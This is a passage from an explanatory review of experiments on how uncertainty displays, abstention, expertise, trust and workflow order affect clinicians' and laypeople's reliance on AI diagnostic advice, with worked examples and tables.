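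None of the displays reduced overreliance. Participants who had disagreed with a wrong AI answer switched to it 44% of the time with no confidence shown, 50% with raw percentages, 61% with calibrated percentages and 57% with frequencies. These differences could easily be due to chance.

The displays had little opportunity to help because the AI's confidence was usually high even when it was wrong. Participants disagreed with wrong advice 86 times. The published figures imply that the AI's raw confidence was 94% in 43 of these cases, 82% in 37 and 64% in only six. Its average over all 15 images was 88%, so participants who paid attention to it had little reason to resist most of the wrong advice.

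### Doubt expressed in words

Words suit language models, which already answer in sentences, but they are less exact than numbers. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 404 American laypeople eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that got four of the questions right. In two groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems").

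| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy compared with answers that never expressed doubt. The effects of impersonal doubt were smaller and could be due to chance.

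The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the phrases gave no information about which answers were wrong. The phrases may have helped by leading people to better sources. Participants could search the internet, and those in the first-person group reported doing so for 34% of the answers with doubt and 23% of those without. A clinician looking at an ambiguous image may have no comparable source to consult.

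Uninformative doubt is also more useful when the AI is often wrong, as it was here. In the impersonal group, adding doubt to an answer raised participants' accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. If doubt had the same effects with an AI that was right 80% of the time, it would lower overall accuracy by about six percentage points. By the same calculation, first-person doubt would leave overall accuracy almost unchanged.

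The wording also affected what people thought caused the uncertainty. About 21% of participants who saw first-person doubt attributed it to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal doubt. The impersonal group more often thought that the question was hard or that the evidence conflicted (52% against 41%). This could matter in diagnosis, because the right response depends on whether the uncertainty comes from the model's limitations or from ambiguous evidence. "I'm not sure" beside a blurred photograph might lead a dermatologist to rely on their own reading when a sharper photograph would be more useful.

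A few participants thought the phrases were included to avoid liability. Clinicians who interpret them that way may ignore them. In the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians trusted the AI about equally whether it reported "strong evidence" or "some evidence".

### Marking the uncertain parts of an answer

A language model's answer may contain several claims, some more certain than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether people benefit from seeing which parts are uncertain. They gave 192 Americans with university degrees, none of whom worked in medicine, eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. The answers appeared with no uncertainty estimate, with one score for the whole answer, with a score for each step of the argument, or with the uncertain words highlighted.

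Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often (73%, compared with 67% when they saw no uncertainty). They agreed more both when the AI was right (89% against 83%) and when it was wrong (57% against 52%). This may be because highlighting a few words makes the rest of the answer look reliable.

Scores for each step did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but they made people check its answers less. Participants opened the AI's sources for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without the scores, and also searched the web less. They may have felt that inspecting the argument was enough. None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group.

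Highlighted words are especially easy to misread. The highlighting shows how likely the model was to choose each word, not how likely the claim is to be true. If a model was equally likely to write "harmless" or "benign", the word it chose may be highlighted even if it would give the same diagnosis every time. The step scores came from a different method, in which the model rated its own confidence, so the experiment can't show whether the level of detail or the method of estimation made the difference.

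### How people use prediction sets

A prediction set shows uncertainty by its length and names the alternatives. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps. They randomly assigned 450 laypeople to name an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, identify the emotion in an online comment, or classify a name in a sentence. Participants worked without help, with the model's top three answers every time, or with a prediction set whose length varied. For each task, both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and participants knew how often.

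On all three tasks, people were more accurate with prediction sets than with top-three lists (59.1% versus 55.4% in the emotion task, for example). The advantage was greatest when the set contained only one answer, so people seem to have benefited mainly from seeing when the model was confident. But when the model is confident and wrong, the set would usually contain only a wrong answer.

The trial doesn't show that prediction sets are better than percentages, because no group saw the model's top answer with a percentage. People with prediction sets were also less accurate than the model alone on two of the three tasks. In the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time. In the photograph task, people did better than the model even without help. Participants had 20 practice examples and saw the right answer after every decision, which clinicians rarely do.

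Doctors might use the same prediction set in very different ways. Hullman and colleagues point out that the set doesn't show which of its diagnoses is more likely, so there is no single best way to turn it into a decision. They describe several strategies, which would produce different results for the pigmented spot. Suppose a doctor thinks the spot is 60% likely to be a mole, 30% a wart and 10% melanoma before seeing the set "mole or melanoma".

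| How the doctor uses the list | Resulting chance of melanoma |
|---|---|
| Treats both diagnoses as equally likely | 50% |
| Gives the list 95% in total and divides it in proportion to their own opinion | 14% |
| Prepares for the worst diagnosis on the list | Acts as if it were melanoma |

The AI's own figure is 22%, which the list does not show. If the doctor would order a biopsy at 20%, the AI's figure would justify one, but the doctor's rescaled opinion would not.

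The stated 95% is an average over patients, not the chance that a particular list contains the true diagnosis. A list may also differ from the diagnoses an expert would consider. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, prediction sets exactly matched the set of labels experts gave an image only about a third of the time.

Doctors can use a prediction set for some purposes without knowing which diagnosis is most likely. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which clinicians said they would use the sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. A doctor who uses a set this way needs to know how often it omits the dangerous condition when the patient has it. Sets that contain the correct diagnosis 95% of the time, averaged over all conditions, could still omit a rare condition for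 most of the patients who have it.

Those clinicians described how they would use prediction sets, which is weaker evidence than diagnoses they made with them. In the closest comparison, the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, a list of five diagnoses did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy. A list that always contains five diagnoses can't show uncertainty by its length, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from true prediction sets.

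### Past performance on similar cases

A display can also show how often the AI was right about similar patients. The model does not have to estimate its own confidence as a percentage, and the approach may feel familiar to clinicians, who already judge a test partly by how well it works in patients like theirs.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of information with other displays. They asked 272 American laypeople to predict whether people in a census survey earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. To find similar cases, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the AI would be wrong. The tree sorted the people in the survey into groups by features such as age and education, and the display showed how often the AI had been right in the relevant group.

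| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only participants who saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases did significantly better than those without AI. Seeing the AI's overall accuracy made people follow it more often, but that figure was the same for every prediction, so it couldn't help them decide which to reject.

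*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses this experiment to recommend showing physicians information about similar cases, although no physicians took part. It describes this information as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, but the original results point the other way. The odds that participants would follow a confident error were 2.8 times as high when they saw the AI's confidence, and 1.9 times as high when they saw its accuracy on similar cases, as when they saw only its prediction. If people would otherwise follow 70% of such errors, they would follow about 87% when shown the AI's confidence and 81% when shown its accuracy on similar cases. Information about similar cases may therefore have done less harm than confidence scores, though the difference was not significant.

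Both displays did reduce the odds of following wrong advice that they flagged as less reliable than average, by about 39% for the confidence display and 45% for the similar-cases display.

The experiment can't show whether past performance can help identify errors that confidence doesn't, because Behzad and colleagues chose test cases where both figures were above 80% or both were below it. Half of the AI's errors had both figures above 80%. Testing whether past performance adds anything would require cases where one figure is above 80% and the other is below it.

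Clinicians could also misread "similar". A dermatologist might assume it means the same kind of lesion on the same skin type, when the software has matched patients by age and body part. A percentage based on few past cases is also imprecise. If the AI was right in seven of ten similar cases, its true accuracy in such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and a display that shows only "70%" hides that range.

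### Whether uncertainty cues reduce all reliance

Any of these displays might make people trust the AI less, so that they reject good advice along with bad. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, provide some evidence for this. They had 400 American laypeople answer two logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimate the number of beans or sweets in two jars, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Good and bad advice were equally common. Some participants saw the advice with its uncertain words highlighted, some saw it with a fixed reminder to verify it, and some saw the reasoning but not the final answer.

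On the logic questions, highlighting words and leaving out the answer both made people better at rejecting bad advice. People also tended to accept good advice less often, although that decline was not significant. In the jar task, leaving out the answer significantly reduced the use of good advice, and highlighting made people less likely to adopt good advice in full.

The reminder was the only intervention that improved the balance between accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, and it did so only on the logic questions. Since it was the same every time, it couldn't have shown people which advice was wrong. It may have prompted them to check the reasoning themselves, which is much easier with a logic question than with a jar of beans. None of the interventions significantly changed overall accuracy. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a permanent reminder.

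Fregosi and colleagues show that a confidence cue helps much more when it identifies errors. They had 184 laypeople solve 20 logic puzzles with a simulated AI that was right about half of them and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. It rose by only two points where the AI was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. The researchers call these two cases good and poor calibration, but they are closer to good and poor separation of right answers from wrong ones.

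Low AI confidence made people reject right advice as well as wrong advice. Fregosi and colleagues calculated an index of how often people who started with a wrong answer rejected right advice. An index of 1 means they rejected it as often as they accepted it. The index was 0.53 when the AI's confidence was high and 5.96 when it was low. Everyone saw the same labels on the same puzzles, so differences between the puzzles could explain some of this gap.

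The income-prediction experiment shows that uncertainty cues don't always reduce reliance. Seeing either the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases roughly doubled the odds that people would follow correct advice. These displays could reassure people as well as warn them, unlike the reminder Bo and colleagues tested, so the objection is strongest against displays that only warn. Displays that also show when the AI is reliable can lead people to use more good advice, but they also increase trust in confident errors.

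The best evidence from professionals is mixed. In the trial by Lester and colleagues, pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty followed less of its wrong advice but also slightly less of its correct advice.

### When to withhold a diagnosis

An abstaining system acts on its own uncertainty estimate, giving no diagnosis and leaving the case to a clinician if its confidence is below a threshold. When there are only two possible diagnoses, a prediction set may contain one, both or neither, as *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* explains. A set that contains both "benign" and "premalignant" rules out neither, so it can have the same effect as abstaining.

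The best threshold depends on what happens to the patient after the system abstains. If clinicians always follow the diagnoses they see, and the system's confidence is calibrated, the rule is:

show the diagnosis if confidence > clinician's accuracy − (cost of referral / cost of a wrong diagnosis)

The clinician's accuracy is the chance that they would be right about this case without the AI. Suppose a referral is a tenth as bad as a wrong diagnosis. If a specialist is always right, the threshold should be 90%. If the clinician who takes over is right only 80% of the time, it should be 70%. With a threshold of 90%, that clinician would also have to diagnose patients for whom the AI was 85% likely to be right. The rule makes premise 4 explicit, because withholding a diagnosis helps only if the clinician is more accurate than the AI by enough to justify the referral.

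Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining diagnoses more accurate but leaves more patients without one. The imaginary model from earlier has 95% confidence in its diagnoses for 140 patients and 45% for the other 60. If it gives a diagnosis only above 80% confidence, it covers 70% of patients and makes seven errors instead of 40, but it also withholds 27 correct diagnoses. Overall accuracy therefore improves only if clinicians correctly diagnose more than 27 of the other 60 patients.

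### A polyp system that abstains

The polyp system AI4CRP shows this trade-off in real patients. The published accuracy of its full and abstaining versions implies these results:

| Polyps | Number | AI right | AI wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51 | 41 | 10 | 80.4% |
| Diagnosis given | 37 | 33 | 4 | 89.2% |
| Diagnosis withheld | 14 | 8 | 6 | 57.1% |

Withholding 14 diagnoses removed six of the ten errors. Accuracy rose from 80.4% to 89.2%, but the second figure leaves out the difficult polyps, so the rise does not mean that more patients received the right diagnosis. If an endoscopist diagnosed eight of those 14 polyps correctly, overall accuracy would still be 80.4%, and if they diagnosed ten correctly, it would be 84.3%. The endoscopists in van der Zander and colleagues' trust experiment were right 69.3% of the time unaided, which would give about ten, but polyps that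 are hard for the AI may also be harder than average for endoscopists. With only 51 polyps, a few different results could change these estimates considerably.

### What abstention solves and what it leaves

Abstention avoids several of the misunderstandings described above. If uncertain predictions produce no score, an endoscopist can't mistake a near-certain benign score for low confidence. A doubtful diagnosis also can't mislead a clinician who never sees it.

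The clinician also loses whatever useful information the doubtful prediction contained. In the earlier polyp example, even advice that was 60% reliable should have raised the doctor's estimate of the probability of adenoma by nine percentage points. This loss is small if doctors would have ignored the advice anyway, as many participants did in the puzzle experiment when the AI's confidence was low.

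When the system abstains, the display has to make that clear. In software that marks suspicious areas, an unmarked image normally means that the AI found nothing suspicious. If the system also leaves an image unmarked when it is unsure, a radiologist may mistake an abstention for an all-clear. GI Genius avoids this by displaying "no-prediction".

Withholding low-confidence diagnoses doesn't prevent confident errors. AI4CRP still gave four wrong diagnoses, and a higher threshold would remove them only if they scored closer to the cut-off than many correct diagnoses did. A threshold also wouldn't have caught the misdiagnoses that models made with high confidence in RadLE 2.0.

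Withholding uncertain diagnoses may also increase trust in those that remain. Some increase is justified, since AI4CRP was right more often when it gave a diagnosis. But an endoscopist who knows the system withholds doubtful predictions may check the others less carefully, including the four that are wrong. The laypeople in the income-prediction experiment followed confident errors more often when the display made the AI seem reliable. Researchers could test whether abstention has the same effect by giving two groups identical diagnoses and telling only one that the system withholds uncertain predictions.

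The risk is greater if the AI reads some images alone. A breast-screening programme could let the AI give the final result when its confidence is high and send all other mammograms to radiologists. This would save reading time, and no one would have to interpret a confidence score. It would also keep most of the AI's readings separate from the radiologists', much as Agarwal and colleagues recommend for chest X-rays.

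However, no radiologist would see the mammograms that the software confidently cleared. Suppose it clears 6,000 of 10,000 mammograms, and four of the 6,000 show cancers, three of which radiologists would have found. Three women would then miss a diagnosis at that screening. When the software only advises, a reader may still notice a cancer that it missed, as readers in the study by Taib and colleagues sometimes did.

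## The clinician's expertise, prior trust and order of work

Two clinicians can respond sensibly to the same uncertainty estimate and still reach different diagnoses. Suppose two doctors both think a mole is harmless, one with 60% confidence and the other with 90%, and an AI then calls it a melanoma. If the base rate is even and the AI's evidence is independent of the doctors', Bayes' rule gives these chances of melanoma:

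| AI's confidence in melanoma | Doctor who was 60% sure the mole was harmless | Doctor who was 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 61% | 21% |
| 95% | 93% | 68% |

AI advice given with 70% confidence should change the mind of a less confident doctor but not of a more confident one. The benefit to the patient depends on whether the more confident doctor has good reason to be so sure. An estimate of the AI's uncertainty can't correct doctors who overrate their own accuracy.

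People tend to keep answers they feel sure of. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each one-point increase in people's confidence in their own answer was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation. Clinicians who are confident and wrong may therefore be the hardest to correct.

### Laypeople and physicians diagnosing skin conditions

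Expertise should help people recognise when their own judgement is better than the AI's. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 623 laypeople with 153 primary care physicians. The laypeople decided whether skin images showed melanoma or a mole. The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each image without a short list to choose from. Everyone assessed 12 images, and the AI was right about roughly ten of them. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. The others saw an explanation, which was a heatmap, a set of similar images or a paragraph from a language model.

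Laypeople followed wrong advice in every format, and most of all when it came with a written explanation.

| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

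Their overall accuracy still rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, because the AI was usually right. The physicians' accuracy, counting only their first diagnosis, rose 21.5 percentage points from 11.5%, and wrong advice hardly changed it in any format. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026), Xu's explanation is that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while laypeople use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

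But the physicians' accuracy doesn't show that they noticed the AI's errors. They were right so rarely on their own that wrong advice could barely lower their accuracy. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has accepted its error, but scores the same as before. Wrong advice could lower the laypeople's accuracy much more, because they were right about 70% of the time unaided.

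The two tasks also differ in how many answers remain after someone rejects wrong advice. A layperson has only one left, so it must be right. A physician still has to find the correct diagnosis among hundreds of skin diseases, and most of these physicians could not do that from a photograph. Premise 4 therefore fails in most of their cases if their only alternative to the AI is their own reading of the image. A low confidence score could still help the patient if it led the physician to consult a dermatologist.

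Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which is a fairer test of expertise. More of the students were "deferential", meaning that they gave correct answers only when the AI was correct. However, this definition includes people who rejected the AI's answer and then made a different mistake. Because the AI was wrong on two of the 12 images, a physician who ignored it and was right 11.5% of the time would still count as deferential about 78% of the time. The measure therefore reflects diagnostic skill as well as trust, which may also explain much of why deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice.

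The physicians improved most when they saw only the AI's prediction and confidence (by 25.8 points) and least with written explanations (by 17.7), but this difference could be due to chance. Written explanations brought the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. The experiment didn't test a prediction alone, so it can't isolate the effect of showing the AI's confidence. This appears to be the skin study that HospiMedica described.

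In other experiments, expertise gave less protection against wrong advice. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, physicians at every level of expertise often failed to reject wrong advice. In the mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of moderately experienced radiologists from 81% to 25%, almost as low as that of inexperienced ones. Expert endoscopists were worse than non-experts at resisting wrong advice.

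### What people think they know

People may also use an uncertainty estimate differently depending on how much they think they know. Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, tested this with 201 non-clinicians from an online panel. Participants identified the plant or animal in each of 32 images, choosing from six labels. They answered alone, then saw the AI's ranking of the labels and answered again. About half also saw a probability and a coloured bar for each label. At the end, participants rated on a six-point scale how well they could identify plants and animals.

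Final accuracy was 57% with the probabilities and 52% without them. The difference was seven points for plants, which participants said they knew less about, and four points for animals. The researchers suggest that people treated the AI as an expert on plants and as a second opinion on animals.

Seeing probabilities raised confidence among people who rated their knowledge low and lowered it among those who rated it high. For animals, the published estimates imply an increase of about 12 percentage points at a knowledge rating of 1, no change at 4 and a decrease of about 8 points at 6. These effects nearly cancelled out on average, so reporting only average confidence would have hidden them.

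Lowering the confidence of self-described experts was probably appropriate here, because they were not consistently more accurate than other participants. But a dermatologist who is more accurate than a general practitioner should remain more confident, and a display that evens out their confidence could lead the dermatologist to give up correct diagnoses. The knowledge ratings are a weak measure of expertise, since participants gave them after the task and may have based them on how well they thought they had done. Even when they saw probabilities, participants were slightly less accurate than the AI's first choice, which was right 59% of the time.

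### Trust carried over from earlier cases

Clinicians who regularly use an AI already have an opinion of it when they see its next estimate. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tracked such opinions from case to case in experiments where laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed fictitious patients from their symptoms.

The doctors were recruited online, with 20 in each group, and worked through 30 cases. In each case, a doctor chose from four diagnoses, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and confidence, and made a final choice. The doctor then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers used that rating to predict what the doctor would do in the next case. The AI was right 71% of the time, and the doctors alone were right 74% of the time. The AI's confidence ranged from 50% to 95% and was perfectly calibrated by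 design.

In cases where doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The screen showed a well-calibrated confidence score every time, but this did not remove the influence of earlier trust.

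Some of these errors would occur even if doctors used the score perfectly. A hypothetical doctor who has a 74% chance of being right in every case, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, would do best to follow the AI in a disagreement only if its confidence is above 74%. With confidence spread evenly between 50% and 95%, as it was here, this doctor would accept about 26% of the wrong advice and reject about 46% of the correct advice. By this standard, doctors with low trust rejected far too much correct advice, while the 26% of wrong advice that doctors with high trust accepted is not excessive in itself. Real doctors can do better than the hypothetical one because they find some cases easier than others.

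The researchers also did not assign trust at random. Doctors who distrusted the AI may have differed from the others in skill or confidence, so the pattern doesn't prove that low trust caused the rejections.

Srinivasan and Thomason then adapted the assistance to the doctor's trust. When trust was 4 or lower, the AI added a short argument for its diagnosis. When trust was above 8, it added one or two reasons why the diagnosis might be wrong. GPT-4o had written both kinds of text in advance.

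| When the AI added text | Change in the error it targeted | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust: supporting argument | Underreliance down 13% to 31% | Up 10% to 19% |
| High trust: reasons for doubt | Overreliance down 10% to 23% | Up 8% to 20% |

The ranges cover both the doctors and the laypeople and apply only to disagreements at those levels of trust. Using both kinds of text with the same person worked better than using either alone. Showing the doctors the supporting argument regardless of their trust made them less accurate.

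Some of the benefit may have come from extra time. People who saw a supporting argument had to wait 15 seconds before making a final choice. In a separate test with laypeople, a ten-second pause at moments of high trust reduced overreliance even with no explanation shown. A message that the AI was "thinking", shown for ten seconds at moments of low trust, did not help.

Unlike an uncertainty estimate, the added text encourages a distrustful doctor to rely more on the AI and a trusting one to rely less on it, whether or not the AI is right about that patient. This can correct a general bias, but the doctor still needs the confidence score, or their own knowledge, to tell which advice to follow. The score would be of little help if it is poor at separating the AI's correct advice from its wrong advice.

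It would also be hard to use in a hospital. After every case, the doctors in the experiment learned the correct diagnosis and then rated their trust, but clinicians rarely find out the correct diagnosis so quickly. The researchers tried to estimate people's trust from their earlier decisions and results instead, but the best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's actual ratings.

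### Diagnosing before or after seeing the AI

A clinician who diagnoses the patient before seeing the AI's advice has an independent opinion to compare with it. One who sees the advice first may look mainly for evidence that supports it, a form of anchoring. The order could also affect what it takes for an uncertainty estimate to change the clinician's mind. A high confidence score would have to lead a clinician who diagnosed first to give up their own diagnosis, while a low score would have to make one who saw the advice first doubt what the AI had just suggested.

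Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see the AI's output either before or after giving their first answer. Everyone answered twice, and the group that saw the output first later reconsidered their answers with it hidden. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy among either laypeople or physicians. More physicians counted as deferential when they saw the AI's output first, with the largest increase (19 percentage points) among those who saw written explanations. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians diagnose first, but their evidence for this rests largely on a measure that mixes trust with skill.

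A trial with a language model also found little overall difference between seeing the AI's analysis first and answering first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians using conventional resources scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%. This difference was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On final diagnoses and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher.

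The AI may have anchored on the doctors too. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. If a language model reads the doctor's opinion before giving its own, its agreement is weak evidence that the doctor is right, and a high confidence score could lead the doctor to count the same opinion twice. Software can avoid this by generating the AI's answer before the AI sees the doctor's, then hiding that answer until the doctor has responded.

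Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice may protect clinicians from wrong advice but also make them reject good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six studies of over 300 medical professionals who interpreted knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart recordings or endoscopy images. All of them gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, which was about 80% accurate in most of the studies. When the AI disagreed, they kept their own diagnosis 72% of the time, ranging from 56% for spinal X-rays to 87% for knee scans. They failed to adopt correct advice more often than they gave up a correct diagnosis for wrong advice.

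Keeping one's own answer is often right, and in two of the six studies the AI was less accurate than the average participant. None of the six compared diagnosing first with seeing the advice first, so diagnosing first may not be what causes the reluctance to switch. Still, an uncertainty display in this kind of workflow would need to make confident advice more persuasive and doubtful advice less persuasive. Making the advice optional, as in one of the endoscopy experiments, may not reach clinicians who are confident but wrong.

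### Asking physicians to judge the AI's list

Software could ask clinicians to judge for themselves how reliable the AI is, instead of showing them. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 medical histories taken by AI Monshin, a program that questions patients on a tablet and lists ten possible diagnoses. The lists contained the correct diagnosis in half the cases. Physicians had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. Ten of them also had to say whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list.

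The question did not improve their diagnoses. Physicians who answered it were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. They had no confidence scores or other information about which lists to trust. At the end, they estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5% on average, compared with 45% in the other group. This difference wasn't significant either, but there was no sign that the question made physicians more sceptical.

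Among the physicians who judged the lists, diagnostic accuracy was 54.5% when their judgement was right and 20.8% when it was wrong. But the two sets of cases were very different, so we can't conclude from this gap that better-placed trust led to better diagnoses.

| Physician's judgement of the list | Correct diagnosis on the list | Correct diagnosis not on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87 | 36 | 123 |
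| Wrong | 13 | 64 | 77 |

Physicians usually said that the list contained the correct diagnosis, so whether they were right depended largely on whether it did. The list contained the correct diagnosis in 71% of the cases they judged correctly, but in only 17% of the cases they misjudged.

That difference alone could produce the gap in accuracy. Suppose physicians find the correct diagnosis 73% of the time when it is on the list and 10% of the time when it isn't, and that their judgement of the list has no effect. They would be right in about 67 of the 123 cases where they judged the list correctly and 16 of the 77 where they misjudged it, which are the numbers Sakamoto and colleagues observed. The study's statistical model adjusted for how common the disease was and how typical the symptoms were, but not for whether the correct diagnosis was on the list.

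A correct diagnosis could also lead to a correct judgement of the AI, rather than the other way round. A physician who has already worked out that the patient has appendicitis can check whether appendicitis is on the AI's list. To show that better-placed trust improves diagnosis, researchers would have to help some physicians place their trust better, for example by giving them an informative estimate, and compare their diagnoses with those of other physicians on the same cases.

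### When lowering trust does more harm than good

Many proposed safeguards aim to make clinicians more cautious, but excessive caution also leads to errors. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) studied 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries. Participants checked 50 patients' head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. They assessed every patient in three separate sessions: once without AI, once with its prediction, and once with its prediction and annotations on the scan.

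They tended to reject correct advice when uncertainty was high, and this harmed their performance more than accepting wrong advice did. The annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance, especially in difficult cases with bleeding. As in the endoscopy experiments, such a result depends partly on how often the AI is right. The result is consistent with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists gave an AI's evidence too little weight, though their X-ray experiment used a different AI and task.

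A cue that lowers trust in all of an AI's answers can help one clinician and harm another, even if both respond to it in the same way. Suppose a general physician and a specialist each disagree with an AI on 200 head scans about whether there is bleeding, so one side is right each time. The AI is right in 150 of its disagreements with the physician, but in only 50 of those with the specialist. Both clinicians follow the AI in 80% of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong, until a warning lowers this to 60%.

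| | General physician | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without the warning | 70 | 130 |
| Errors prevented by the warning | 10 | 30 |
| Errors caused by the warning | 30 | 10 |
| Errors with the warning | 90 | 110 |

The physician follows 10 fewer wrong predictions but rejects 30 more correct ones, so the warning causes three times as many errors as it prevents. The specialist follows 30 fewer wrong predictions and rejects 10 more correct ones. Neither can tell from the warning which predictions are wrong, and whether it reduces errors overall depends entirely on whether the clinician or the AI is usually right when they disagree.

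The physician could still benefit from a more selective cue. If the cue reduced how often they followed wrong advice from 80% to 50%, but reduced how often they followed correct advice only from 80% to 76%, it would prevent 15 errors and cause six. Because the AI's advice is correct three times as often as it is wrong when the physician disagrees with it, a cue prevents more errors than it causes only if the drop in following wrong advice is more than three times the drop in following correct advice. The more accurate the AI is compared with the clinician, the more selective the cue has to be.
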